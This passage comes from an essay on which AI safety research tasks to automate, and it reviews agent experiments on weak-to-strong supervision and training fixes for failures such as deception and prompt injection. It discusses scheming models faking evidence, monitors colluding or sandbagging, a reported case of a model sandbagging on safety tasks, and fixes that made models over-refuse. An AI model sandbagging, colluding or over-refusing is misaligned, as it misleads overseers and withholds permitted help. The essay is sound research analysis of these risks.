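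This answers part of the objection. If people can find out which methods improve their judgement, tasks that are hard to supervise now may become easier to supervise. But all these experiments use problems with known answers, and an overall safety assessment doesn't have one. A level-three physics problem is much more like a level-two problem than like the question of whether a model is scheming. Moving from such problems to safety assessments requires the kind of generalisation that Bowkis and colleagues say nobody can yet predict.

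Carlsmith also acknowledges that the physics experiment doesn't work on a scheming AI, which could manipulate the evidence about how it will behave later. People therefore can't use the experiment to find out whether the next model is scheming, but it can help them decide how far to rely on agents that they already have good reason to think aren't scheming.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Carlsmith accepts that making a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, is partly conceptual work, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, Carlsmith still accepts that alignment may need a lot of conceptual research. In an online discussion of the first essay, Carlsmith wrote that people still have to interpret test results, for instance to notice that one measure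 is better than another, but have "rich empirical feedback loops" to help them.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how far people can get with the judgement they have. Carlsmith hopes it will be enough to reach an alignment MVP. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, people's judgement is already unreliable and will become less reliable as they base it on more and more AI-generated research. Carlsmith gives a good reason to have agents run these experiments now, but the experiments would have to succeed before anyone could rely on an AI's safety assessment.

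### Experiments that could help decide

Bowkis and colleagues, like Carlsmith, want to use questions that are hard for the people in the experiment but have a known answer. These can come from tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for anyone else. Researchers can also use finished projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends. Older models are useful here because more research has come out since their training.

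Researchers could measure agents' judgement by giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project and comparing how it and people continue the work. They could also ask agents to forecast events that affect one another, such as changes in interest rates and house prices. An agent that treated these events as independent would probably make the same mistake with the ten papers.

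In another experiment, one team would tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with the help of other agents. This would show which kinds of error get past each kind of review. But the errors that training leaves behind may differ from those an agent hides on purpose, so a review that catches the deliberate errors might miss the others.

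Bowkis and colleagues also propose reducing the amount of research people have to read and the number of connections they have to work out. An agent would periodically produce a few new pieces of research meant to capture the findings of a large collection of papers. A second agent would read only the new research and try to predict the original papers' conclusions. The new research would score higher the more accurate those predictions were. However, the score measures only how well the new research leads to the old conclusions, so if the original papers shared a false assumption, the new research could repeat it and still get a perfect score.

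The experiment most relevant to the choice between automation and assistance would compare ways of organising people and agents. Teams of non-experts would use agents to solve research problems that other people had already solved, and each team would work and review its results differently. For example, one team might approve every step, another might read only the final paper, and a third might have a separate agent look for mistakes. Counting how often each kind of team reached the correct result would show which arrangements help people catch mistakes that an expert would recognise, but not which would catch mistakes that all the experts make too.

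## Which tasks to automate first

Safety teams have to decide which tasks to automate before anyone has finished such experiments. Carlsmith would start with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and use the results to help automate conceptual research. This order is sensible if you only want to know what AI can do reliably. But a safety team deciding where to spend its time and money also has to consider that AI companies may automate the easiest tasks without any help.

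### What people look for in a task

In August 2026, Anthropic chose to have its automated alignment researchers work on fixes for known alignment failures. It chose this task because benchmarks could measure the results, a shortage of researchers' time was holding the work back, and the work was comparatively safe to automate.

How reliably people can check a result depends partly on how they set the task. The forum post *takes on automating alignment*, from April 2026, recommends first trying to turn an alignment task into one with a score. One of its examples is filtering training data to remove documents that might teach a model to misbehave. Researchers can ask an agent to increase the reduction in misbehaviour per document removed, which gives them a score that "filter the data well" does not.

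The choice of score still matters. Suppose one filter removes 10,000 documents and cuts the rate of misbehaviour from 20% to 10%, while another removes 1,000 and cuts it from 20% to 16%. If the score is the reduction in misbehaviour per document removed, the second filter scores four times as high. An agent told to raise this score would choose the second filter, even though the first produces a safer model.

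*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) turns the repair of an unsafe model into a scored task. Skye and Eam started with a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that someone had altered to stop refusing harmful requests. They gave an AI agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, 12 hours to make the model safe again without making it less useful. The agent could test its attempts on 338 questions any number of times, but could use another 337 only after committing to a final version. Skye and Eam left out biological and medical questions to avoid triggering the safeguards on the models they were using. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the repaired model is safe on those subjects, which are among the ones people worry about most.

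A task also suits AI better if many agents can work on it at once, as Hobbhahn noted. According to *a note about differential technological development*, this is easiest for research that stays close to observing how today's models behave, since many people can make observations at the same time. Research that needs a good theory has to happen more in sequence, and in the worst case it might need a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory.

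*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) recommends choosing tasks that come up often enough to be worth automating, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within reach of current AI. Labelling the features inside a model meets all three conditions, unlike deciding whether to release a model, which meets none.

People also consider how much other safety work depends on a task. Hobbhahn gives the example of a trusted monitor, a model that a developer trusts to watch a more capable model for signs of sabotage. Before relying on the monitor, the developer needs evidence that it won't collude with the model it is watching. That evidence comes from tests, so the developer also needs to know that the monitor isn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on them. With a working monitor, the developer can use the more capable model for further safety research. If the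 sandbagging test is wrong, every later step may be wrong too. Hobbhahn therefore recommends writing out the assumptions behind an argument that a model is safe, and putting extra effort into automating the work on the earliest ones.

This rule conflicts with another criterion, how much damage an unnoticed error can do. When more work depends on a task, doing it early is more useful, but a hidden mistake in it can also do more damage. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, so researchers have to use proxies, and a badly chosen proxy misleads everyone who uses it. A wrong label on one of a million features will rarely change a decision, but if a threat model leaves out a danger, nobody will test for it, and the tests people do run may all pass.

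Hobbhahn's rule still makes sense if a developer can check the early work separately. For example, researchers could check an automated test for sandbagging by training a model to underperform on purpose and seeing whether the test catches it. Such a check is much harder to find for a threat model.

### Hobbhahn's estimates by field

Hobbhahn applied this kind of thinking to the main fields of safety research in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. The 2025 estimates give an order for automating these fields, but no dates.

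| Field | Running procedures people designed | Doing the research |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Early | Gradually, as in AI research generally |
| Red-teaming | Early | Gradually, as in AI research generally |
| Monitoring | Early, given realistic test environments | Early, through many small improvements |
| Interpretability | Early, once people have settled the conceptual question | Soon for variations on a method, very hard for new approaches |
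| Scalable oversight, deliberately flawed models, the science of deep learning | Little difference for now | Late |
| Threat modelling | The last step in automating evaluations | Late |

Red-teaming, like evaluations, is among the tasks to automate first because it is narrower than AI research as a whole. It also has a clear objective, since an attack either gets the model to misbehave or doesn't. An AI can write an evaluation of how a more capable model tends to behave, since it only has to set up the situation. It is harder for an AI to write a test of abilities it doesn't have itself, though Hobbhahn thinks this may work if a program can verify the answers.

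Hobbhahn expects research automation to be useful soonest in monitoring. An agent can vary many small things, such as the monitor's instructions, the mix of data it trains on, and whether one monitor or several read each transcript. Hobbhahn thinks researchers could make a lot of progress "with almost zero novel insights". The main obstacle is a lack of varied, realistic situations to test monitors in. The best situations would involve a complicated task but misbehaviour that is easy to detect afterwards, for example by checking whether a file contains a particular string. A monitor could then train against an attacking model that keeps getting better at harmless versions of harmful acts. Hobbhahn thinks a developer might spend more than $1 million on computing for this and still see reliable gains.

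Only part of interpretability research is easy to automate, because the hard conceptual work often comes first and the repetitive work follows. Once researchers have decided what a feature is, AI can label features, check the labels for errors and combine features into circuits, which are groups of features that together carry out a computation. Completely new approaches are much harder to automate because they need both new theory and skilled experiments.

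In the fields to automate later, progress depends mostly on new ideas. Hobbhahn thought scalable oversight was still too young for faster experiments to make much difference. Researchers build deliberately flawed models and study how deep learning works mainly to gain insight, so they have less routine work to hand over to AI. Hobbhahn expected many projects in these fields to be harder to automate than a typical capabilities project.

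Within a year, Wen and colleagues' agents had beaten two researchers on a scalable oversight problem. People had already reduced that problem to a single score, so the result doesn't show that Hobbhahn was wrong about the field. It suggests that a field is too broad a category for deciding what to automate, because almost every field contains a few tasks that people can score and many that they can't.

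### What companies have reason to automate

The 2026 forum post *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* ranks ten fields by how soon AI would do the whole research process with few or no people involved. Each field gets up to five points for feedback quality (how easily people can verify the results) and up to five for AI companies' economic incentive to automate it. The writer, who was moving into technical safety research, called the scores a rough, educated guess.

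| Rank | Field | What it involves | Feedback quality | Economic incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scalable oversight | Helping people supervise AI beyond their own ability | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Interpretability | Understanding a model's internal workings | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | AI control | Getting safe work from a model that may be deceptive | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Model organisms | Building flawed models to study | 4 | 2 |
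| 5 | Emergent misalignment | Finding out how narrow training can cause wider misbehaviour | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | Evaluations | Testing what models can do and how they behave | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | Technical governance | Tracking computing hardware, forecasting and similar work | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | Field building | Starting organisations and communities | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | Theoretical alignment | Working out what values AI should have | 1 | 2 |
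| 10 | Agent foundations | Developing theories of how agents reason and act | 1 | 1 |

Interpretability has the highest total score, with nine points, and scalable oversight is second with eight. The writer ranked oversight first and interpretability second because they thought that automating the other fields would depend on good oversight. They admitted that this may be circular, since people might need good oversight before they could safely automate research on it.

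The forum post's ranking differs most from Hobbhahn's on scalable oversight and evaluations. Hobbhahn puts scalable oversight late because it needs new ideas, while the forum post puts it first because companies badly want it. On evaluations, Hobbhahn mostly means AI producing many tests of a kind people have already designed. The forum post gives evaluations only two points for feedback because AI would also have to design new kinds of test, and the writer thought models weren't very good at coming up with new ideas. Both can be right, since people may still do the hardest part of the work long after AI has taken over the rest.

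One reader objected that the parts of alignment that are hardest to automate are also the most important. Another expected all these fields to be automated at about the same time, arguing that models already have enough technical knowledge but lack a general ability to do exploratory research, which will apply to every field once they have it. The writer replied that models will learn some research skills, such as writing code and reviewing work, before others, and that fields relying on those skills will be automated first. So far, the evidence fits this reply better. Even if the second reader is right about full automation, safety teams still have to choose what to automate until then.

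The writer wanted to know which careers would last, and leaned towards governance, evaluations and field building as "safer bets". The incentive scores are also useful to anyone funding automation. Where a score is high, companies will probably pay for the automation themselves, but where it is low, the automation may not happen unless someone else pushes for it.

### Effort where nobody else is pushing

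Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, makes this the main consideration. His *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work (making a particular AI system more aligned).

Cotton-Barratt thinks empirical research needs no special push because it takes almost the same skills as capabilities research. Companies are already trying hard to build agents that can design and run experiments, and once they succeed, safety researchers can use those agents to study safety questions. Earlier in 2026, the researcher David Africa forecast that by mid-2027 agents would be able to do open-ended empirical projects lasting roughly a week, if the length of task they can complete kept doubling about every 129 days. Africa expected theoretical work to lag by six to 12 months.

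When experiments are easy to run, good measures of success become more valuable, because an agent needs a clear target. Cotton-Barratt counts designing these measures as conceptual work, though researchers usually do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part.

The score that Chen and colleagues used for their agents shows why this takes judgement. For each benchmark, Anthropic calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

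closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline).

If a model goes from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, it has closed half the gap. The agents then tried to raise the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the two results multiplied together. Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, while a second method closes 40% on both. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 0.5 to 0.4, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 0.4 to 0.3, because the geometric mean rewards methods that help on every benchmark. An agent can do either calculation instantly, but someone has to decide whether a large improvement on one benchmark can make up for almost none on another.

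Cotton-Barratt would therefore put more effort into automating conceptual research, including the design of measures. This is harder because there is no reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt also calls it "somewhat fraught", since better conceptual research could contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks it is probably worth doing. If people could automate it well, the resulting AI could prepare everything else for automation and work out how far to trust the results. Automating the other two kinds of work would mainly be a way to keep AI safe enough until then.

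AI could help with alignment directly by checking the tasks and data a developer plans to train a model on, or by monitoring a model during training. Later, a model that sincerely wanted to be aligned might help decide how its own training should change it. Cotton-Barratt compares this to meditation, as opposed to brain surgery on yourself. But people would first have to be confident that the model was well-meaning enough.

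Hill-climbing also has a limit in this kind of work. People might be better at designing a sound training process than at measuring how aligned the resulting model is. If so, an agent that pursued the best available score could produce a worse model than an agent that followed people's best guess about how to train it.

Cotton-Barratt's argument about empirical research is strongest for the agents' general skills. But capable agents won't automatically do good safety research. Someone still has to build the test environments, obtain the computing power and make sure the agents try. frmsaul (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks. Progress on capabilities alone wouldn't necessarily fix that.

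Cotton-Barratt and Hobbhahn disagree less than it first seems. Hobbhahn wants people to build safety pipelines that improve as soon as a better model comes out, so both rely on companies to supply better models. Both also want people to prepare good measures. But if a team has money for one more project, Hobbhahn's approach favours a monitoring pipeline that works today, while Cotton-Barratt's favours finding out whether AI can help decide what the monitor should look for.

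### How to make a tool arrive sooner

Choosing a neglected task helps only if extra effort can get it automated sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that companies will eventually build most valuable tools once the technology allows it, so extra effort is unlikely to bring an important one forward by decades. An obviously profitable tool might arrive only weeks or a few months sooner. A tool that is less profitable, harder to imagine, or held up by something other than AI could arrive many months or even years sooner.

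A few months can matter when AI is improving quickly. Suppose that in 12 months companies will have AI that can hide its goals, and that a tool for detecting this will take 15 months to build. If extra effort saves four months, the tool will be ready a month before people need it instead of three months after.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest working on almost every input to a tool. For an assistant that criticises threat models, this might mean:

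- **Data.** Researchers could save their working notes and discussions, which rarely appear in finished papers, and collect examples of threat models with known mistakes.
- **Evaluation.** They could build a benchmark that tests whether an assistant finds those mistakes, or offer a prize for one.
- **Software.** They could write a program that takes the model through a threat model one assumption at a time.
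- **Computing.** They could persuade company leaders to reserve computing power for the assistant before everyone else wants it.
- **Adoption.** They could make the assistant easy to use, protect confidential information, and give safety teams a reason to trust it.

Anyone can start work on most of these tasks without the rest of the industry agreeing, which is an advantage over trying to delay a dangerous technology. However, a benchmark for one skill can also help developers improve others. The best benchmarks would improve safety research while adding little to AI's other abilities.

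The same paper advises against spending time on work that AI will soon be able to do cheaply. This fits Cotton-Barratt's later view of empirical research, though Hobbhahn's argument against waiting still applies when people need the result sooner.

Evaluation is the most popular of these inputs. frmsaul wants safety researchers to build one large benchmark covering many kinds of safety research, because the existing ones are either small or limited to a single area. Such a benchmark could show which models people can trust with which tasks, and might reveal when a new model does suspiciously badly. It might also get AI companies to compete for the best safety research assistant.

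Such a benchmark would probably help most with tasks that already have scores, such as finding hidden flaws or making a model resist attacks. These are largely the tasks Cotton-Barratt expects to need the least help. frmsaul agrees that people would still have to choose the measures and build the threat models. It is also hard to write a scored test for whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models. A safety benchmark would do more to change what gets automated if it included some of these judgements, even if experts had to mark the answers.

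### Rating five tasks

The ratings below show how much the order of tasks depends on the question used to rank them. They are illustrative, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and another researcher could reasonably change many of them.

| Task | How reliably people can check it | How much other work depends on it | How well it splits up | Cost of an unnoticed error | How soon it will happen anyway |
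|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating evaluations | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Labelling features | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Testing training fixes | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Designing a new measure | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Writing a threat model | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Testing training fixes rates highest for ease of checking, because agents can use a held-out test. It also rates highest for likelihood of happening anyway, because companies want agents that can improve training methods of every kind. Programs can score feature labels automatically, and a few bad labels do little harm. Evaluations are easy to generate in bulk, but someone has to read a sample to see whether they test the right thing. Much of the later work depends on measures and threat models, and mistakes in them are hard to see.

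The score for what AI can do first is the sum of the ratings for how easy a task is to check and to split up, plus 6 minus the rating for how much harm an error would do, so that safer tasks score higher. The score for where extra effort matters most is the rating for how much other work depends on the task, plus 6 minus the rating for how soon the task will be automated anyway.

| Task | What can be done first (out of 15) | Where extra effort matters most (out of 10) |
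|---|---|---|
| Labelling features | 13 | 5 |
| Testing training fixes | 12 | 4 |
| Generating evaluations | 11 | 6 |
| Designing a new measure | 6 | 8 |
| Writing a threat model | 4 | 9 |

The two orders are almost opposite. Small disagreements about the ratings could easily rearrange the top three tasks in the first column. For example, if you thought people could check generated evaluations as reliably as training fixes, evaluations would tie for first place. But changing any one rating by two points wouldn't move measures or threat models out of the bottom two. The second column is less stable. If you thought companies were likely to neglect evaluations, evaluations would tie with measures.

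A high score in the second column is a reason to make threat models easier to automate safely, or to build tools for the people who write them, but not to let an agent write them by itself. An agent could collect reports of real incidents and look for any that the current threat model doesn't explain. One group of agents could propose new measures of safety while another tried to raise the score on each without making a model safer. People would then choose among the measures that the second group failed to game. Meanwhile, general-purpose agents could label features and test training fixes.

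The second column also assumes that extra effort works equally well on every task, but it may achieve less when nobody can tell whether the work is improving. If you add the rating for checking to the second column, threat models and measures both score 10 out of 15, and the other three tasks score 9. The case for concentrating on conceptual work therefore depends heavily on whether people can learn to judge it better.

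## Experiments in which AI did the research itself

Testing training fixes was rated near the top of the tasks AI could take on first. Anthropic tried this kind of work on a large scale in two 2026 studies, in which its agents invented training methods and spent days improving them to raise a score. Two other teams gave agents harder targets that year and got much worse results.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

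In the first study, Wen and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a large model is trained on labels from a small one. The small model represents people, and the large one represents AI with more knowledge than people have. The labels are often wrong, and the large model will repeat the errors if it simply learns to copy them. Researchers hope it will instead use what it learned in earlier training to infer the intended task.

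The teacher was an old Qwen chatbot with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model eight times as large. Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Wen and colleagues kept two other tasks for later: judging whether a mathematical answer was right and judging whether a piece of code worked.

The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR. To find the top of the scale, researchers train the same student on correct labels. Then

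PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5, while one that only matches the teacher has a PGR of 0.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods. One trains the student only on labels the teacher was confident about, and another trains it to write critiques that help the teacher. The best result was a PGR of 0.23, or 64.6% on the invented scale.

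Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then took over. Each had an isolated workspace, the code for the published methods, and a forum for reading the others' findings. The correct labels stayed on a separate server, which returned a PGR whenever an agent submitted its student's answers. Wen and colleagues prescribed no workflow, because in earlier trials agents did worse when they had to propose, plan, code and test an idea in a fixed order. Agents following the fixed order went on to a full training run even when an idea rested on a doubtful assumption, while agents free to choose their own steps would check the assumption with a small experiment first.

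Within five days the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, equivalent to 79.4% on the invented scale. They used 800 hours of agent time between them, and the whole run cost about $18,000. Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods they found:

| What the method does | PGR |
|---|---|
| Searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates true from false, trusts the teacher more where the two agree, then adjusts the student by trial and error until swapping the order of the replies no longer changes its answer | 0.93 |
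| Estimates when the teacher tends to be wrong and corrects its labels accordingly | 0.78 |
| Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student already groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| Trains first on the examples the teacher is surest about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Trusts a label less if the student makes little progress on that example during training | 0.62 |

The fourth method is simple to explain, but it scored almost three times as high as the researchers' best method. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' directions to fail. They found most of the ideas intuitive, though they called the third "alien".

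The comparison favors the agents for two reasons. The researchers were tuning methods that other people had published, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Performance on new problems is therefore better evidence than the 0.97.

Wen and colleagues tested two of the top methods on the mathematics and coding tasks. They let themselves adjust the methods' settings but not add or remove parts. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and Anthropic notes that the code score was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

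The team adapted one method to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems to judge how helpful replies are. The score rose by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that corrects the teacher's labels, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the best method would perform. The correction depends on the model having some preference of its own between two replies, and the preferences the team extracted were too weak to be useful. The team had asked for a one-letter answer, and suspects that letting the model reason first might have worked better.

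One failed trial of one method is weak evidence that the agents' ideas don't work on large models. But the method depended on something specific to the models and data the agents used to find it, and Wen and colleagues think this is typical of the agents' work.

### Nine agents with the same idea

Before the agents started, people gave each one a different, deliberately vague hint. One agent's hint might be to try interpretability tools, for example, and another's to change how much weight each training example got. To see if the hints mattered, Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without hints.

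The agents without hints soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had, but the team with hints recovered more than four times as much and improved faster. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, and the team with hints explored a wider range throughout.

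There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be luck. The hints contained very little expertise and seem to have helped mainly by keeping the agents apart, which a program could probably do as well as a person. The detailed ideas that Claude wrote in advance were less useful than vague hints, partly because the agents wasted computing power on the many ideas that sounded principled but didn't work.

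### Ten failures with benchmarks

The second study, by Chen and colleagues, used the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and ten problems instead of one. For each problem, the agents trained a small model to behave better on three to five benchmarks. The team then tested the trained model on a hidden benchmark that measured the same weakness in a different setting.

| Failure | What counts as failing | What is different about the hidden test |
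|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Users push back repeatedly |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | A new family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output | The model acts as an agent with tools |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | New text-based games |
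| Deception | Saying something it knows to be false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries against a source |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the text | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | Cases under a different law |
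| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Each run began with a literature review, which four agents divided among themselves. The first covered general safety training, the second the particular failure, the third its causes and how people measure it, and the fourth recent work in neighbouring areas. They wrote up each method as a recipe, with the settings another agent would need to reproduce it.

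Five research agents then proposed, trained and scored one method after another. Each agent posted its results and code for the other four to build on. It started every attempt from scratch, keeping only a file of notes on what it had tried. The agents could not copy answers from a more capable model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

Because the score was a geometric mean, a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall.

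Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks at once mattered by giving one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, it closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. In larger trials on jailbreaks, three teams each improved results on their own benchmark, but on average their winning methods did almost nothing on the three benchmarks they hadn't seen. On two of the benchmarks, the best-scoring methods often made the model refuse harmless requests as well. Using several benchmarks at once is thus a large part of why the main experiment worked.

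### What the fixes achieved

According to Anthropic, the winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with sycophancy the lowest. The winning method for sycophancy adjusted the model's internal activity to push it away from flattery, recorded the answers it gave in that state, and trained the ordinary model to give similar answers. When Chen and colleagues limited agents to standard training on example answers, using any data they could build, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap.

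For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In Petri's open-ended conversations, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

How much better varied a lot. For two failures, Chen and colleagues used Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 10:

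| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method from the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| The winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning method for deception had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. In Petri's conversations, it moved the model little more than a quarter of the way from 7.5 to the safest possible score. For prompt injection, the winner went about 86% of the way. The last two rows are also nearly the same for both failures, so the agents' climb from the middle of the leaderboard to the top may have achieved very little. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the benchmarks had stopped providing useful signal, the small models couldn't improve any further, or progress had slowed.

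All ten winning methods also made the model worse at following exact instructions, and five of them lowered its score by 9.5 to 12 points. The capability check didn't reject these methods because it used only 200 test questions, too few to reject a method unless the score dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points. A drop in all ten is probably not due to chance, though any single one might be. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that the winning methods preserved general capability. They later changed this to "largely" preserved and removed "reliably" from the title.

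### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea, trained the model three times, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

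The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

A lot of this advantage came from the agents being able to try again. The researchers submitted a plan and never saw a result, while an agent whose method damaged the model could read the score and fix the method half an hour later. A researcher with the same chance might well have fixed some of the ideas that scored zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and researchers.

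The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, which makes their lead over the researchers look bigger than it is. If 150 methods all really closed 50% of the gap, and the noise in scoring had a standard deviation of five points, the highest score would typically be about 63%. Noise like this can't explain why the methods also worked on the hidden tests, which played no part in choosing the top of the leaderboard.

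In the most quoted comparison, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and that six researchers closed 20%. The comparison is also uneven, because the first figure averages the winners of several runs and the second averages all the researchers' proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the researchers' best.

Those two methods were also similar. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would when asked plainly, and both took the right answers from the model itself. The researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agent built pairs of passages that were identical except for one fact. For example, one passage might give Australia's capital as Canberra and the other as Sydney. The model had to continue the true passage and correct the false one. Without such pairs, it might have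 learned to contradict whatever the user wrote.

### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas helped as starting points. In 30 new runs, the agents received one researcher's idea and had to try it faithfully before they could change or abandon it. Another 30 runs started without a human idea. The two groups did about equally well.

Giving each agent a different idea didn't help either. Chen and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, comparing seven teams with no human idea, seven that shared one, and seven whose five members each had their own. The teams with five ideas explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods. All three kinds of team settled on much the same approach. Those without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the margin was too small to mean much.

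The result suggests only that one more idea from a researcher adds little to a good collection of published methods. Human ideas may still be useful, since every agent began by reading a survey of methods that people had published. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals built on a single published technique.

This result differs from the weak-to-strong study, where different starting points made a big difference. The newer agents may have been better at choosing directions on their own. Another possible reason is that these ten failures already had good published remedies, so it did little harm if every agent settled on the same one. Across the ten failures, teams that explored more widely didn't make more progress.

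Agents can produce more original methods when they are required to. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues let an agent train a method only if another model searched the literature and found the method surprising enough. The winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the old ones. In Petri's conversations, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

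### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In these experiments, a capable model improved much smaller ones. To help align its successors, AI will have to improve models more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

Sonnet 5 had to work on all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. Chen and colleagues had already tried this on two open models. The average Petri score, where lower is better, fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the model with 32 billion parameters and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the one with 72 billion. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method. Petri scored each attempt, and the team rejected any that made the model noticeably worse on any one failure, more likely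 to refuse harmless requests, or better at recognising tests.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best one closed 65% of the gap between the early model's score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. The best dataset contained only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, compared with roughly 300,000 pairs of answers in Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open models.

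This is the most striking result in either study, but it is easy to overstate. Sonnet 5 aimed its data at exactly the ten failures the audit measured, while Anthropic's own training has to cover everything else a product might do wrong. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the long training on other tasks that models normally go through before release. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the other model, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of capability. That gap is realistic between one model and the next, but people supervising a superintelligence would face a much larger one.

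### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

The agents in both studies always had a numerical score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave each team's research question to an agent and asked a member of the team to review the agent's paper as if for the conference. Because the teams' papers weren't public, the agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewer had already spent months on the same question.

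One question was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how far people can control them. It came from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and was close to safety research. The other question was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had done so well for Chen and colleagues. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, further credit for experiments, and full web access.

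The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The second agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

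The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, all without human help. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the ones the human teams had started with.

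The agents made poor decisions about what to do with those hypotheses. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-made datasets and abandoned them when the results were weak. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent fundamentally changed course after the first ten hours, although both finished with more than half of their running budget unspent.

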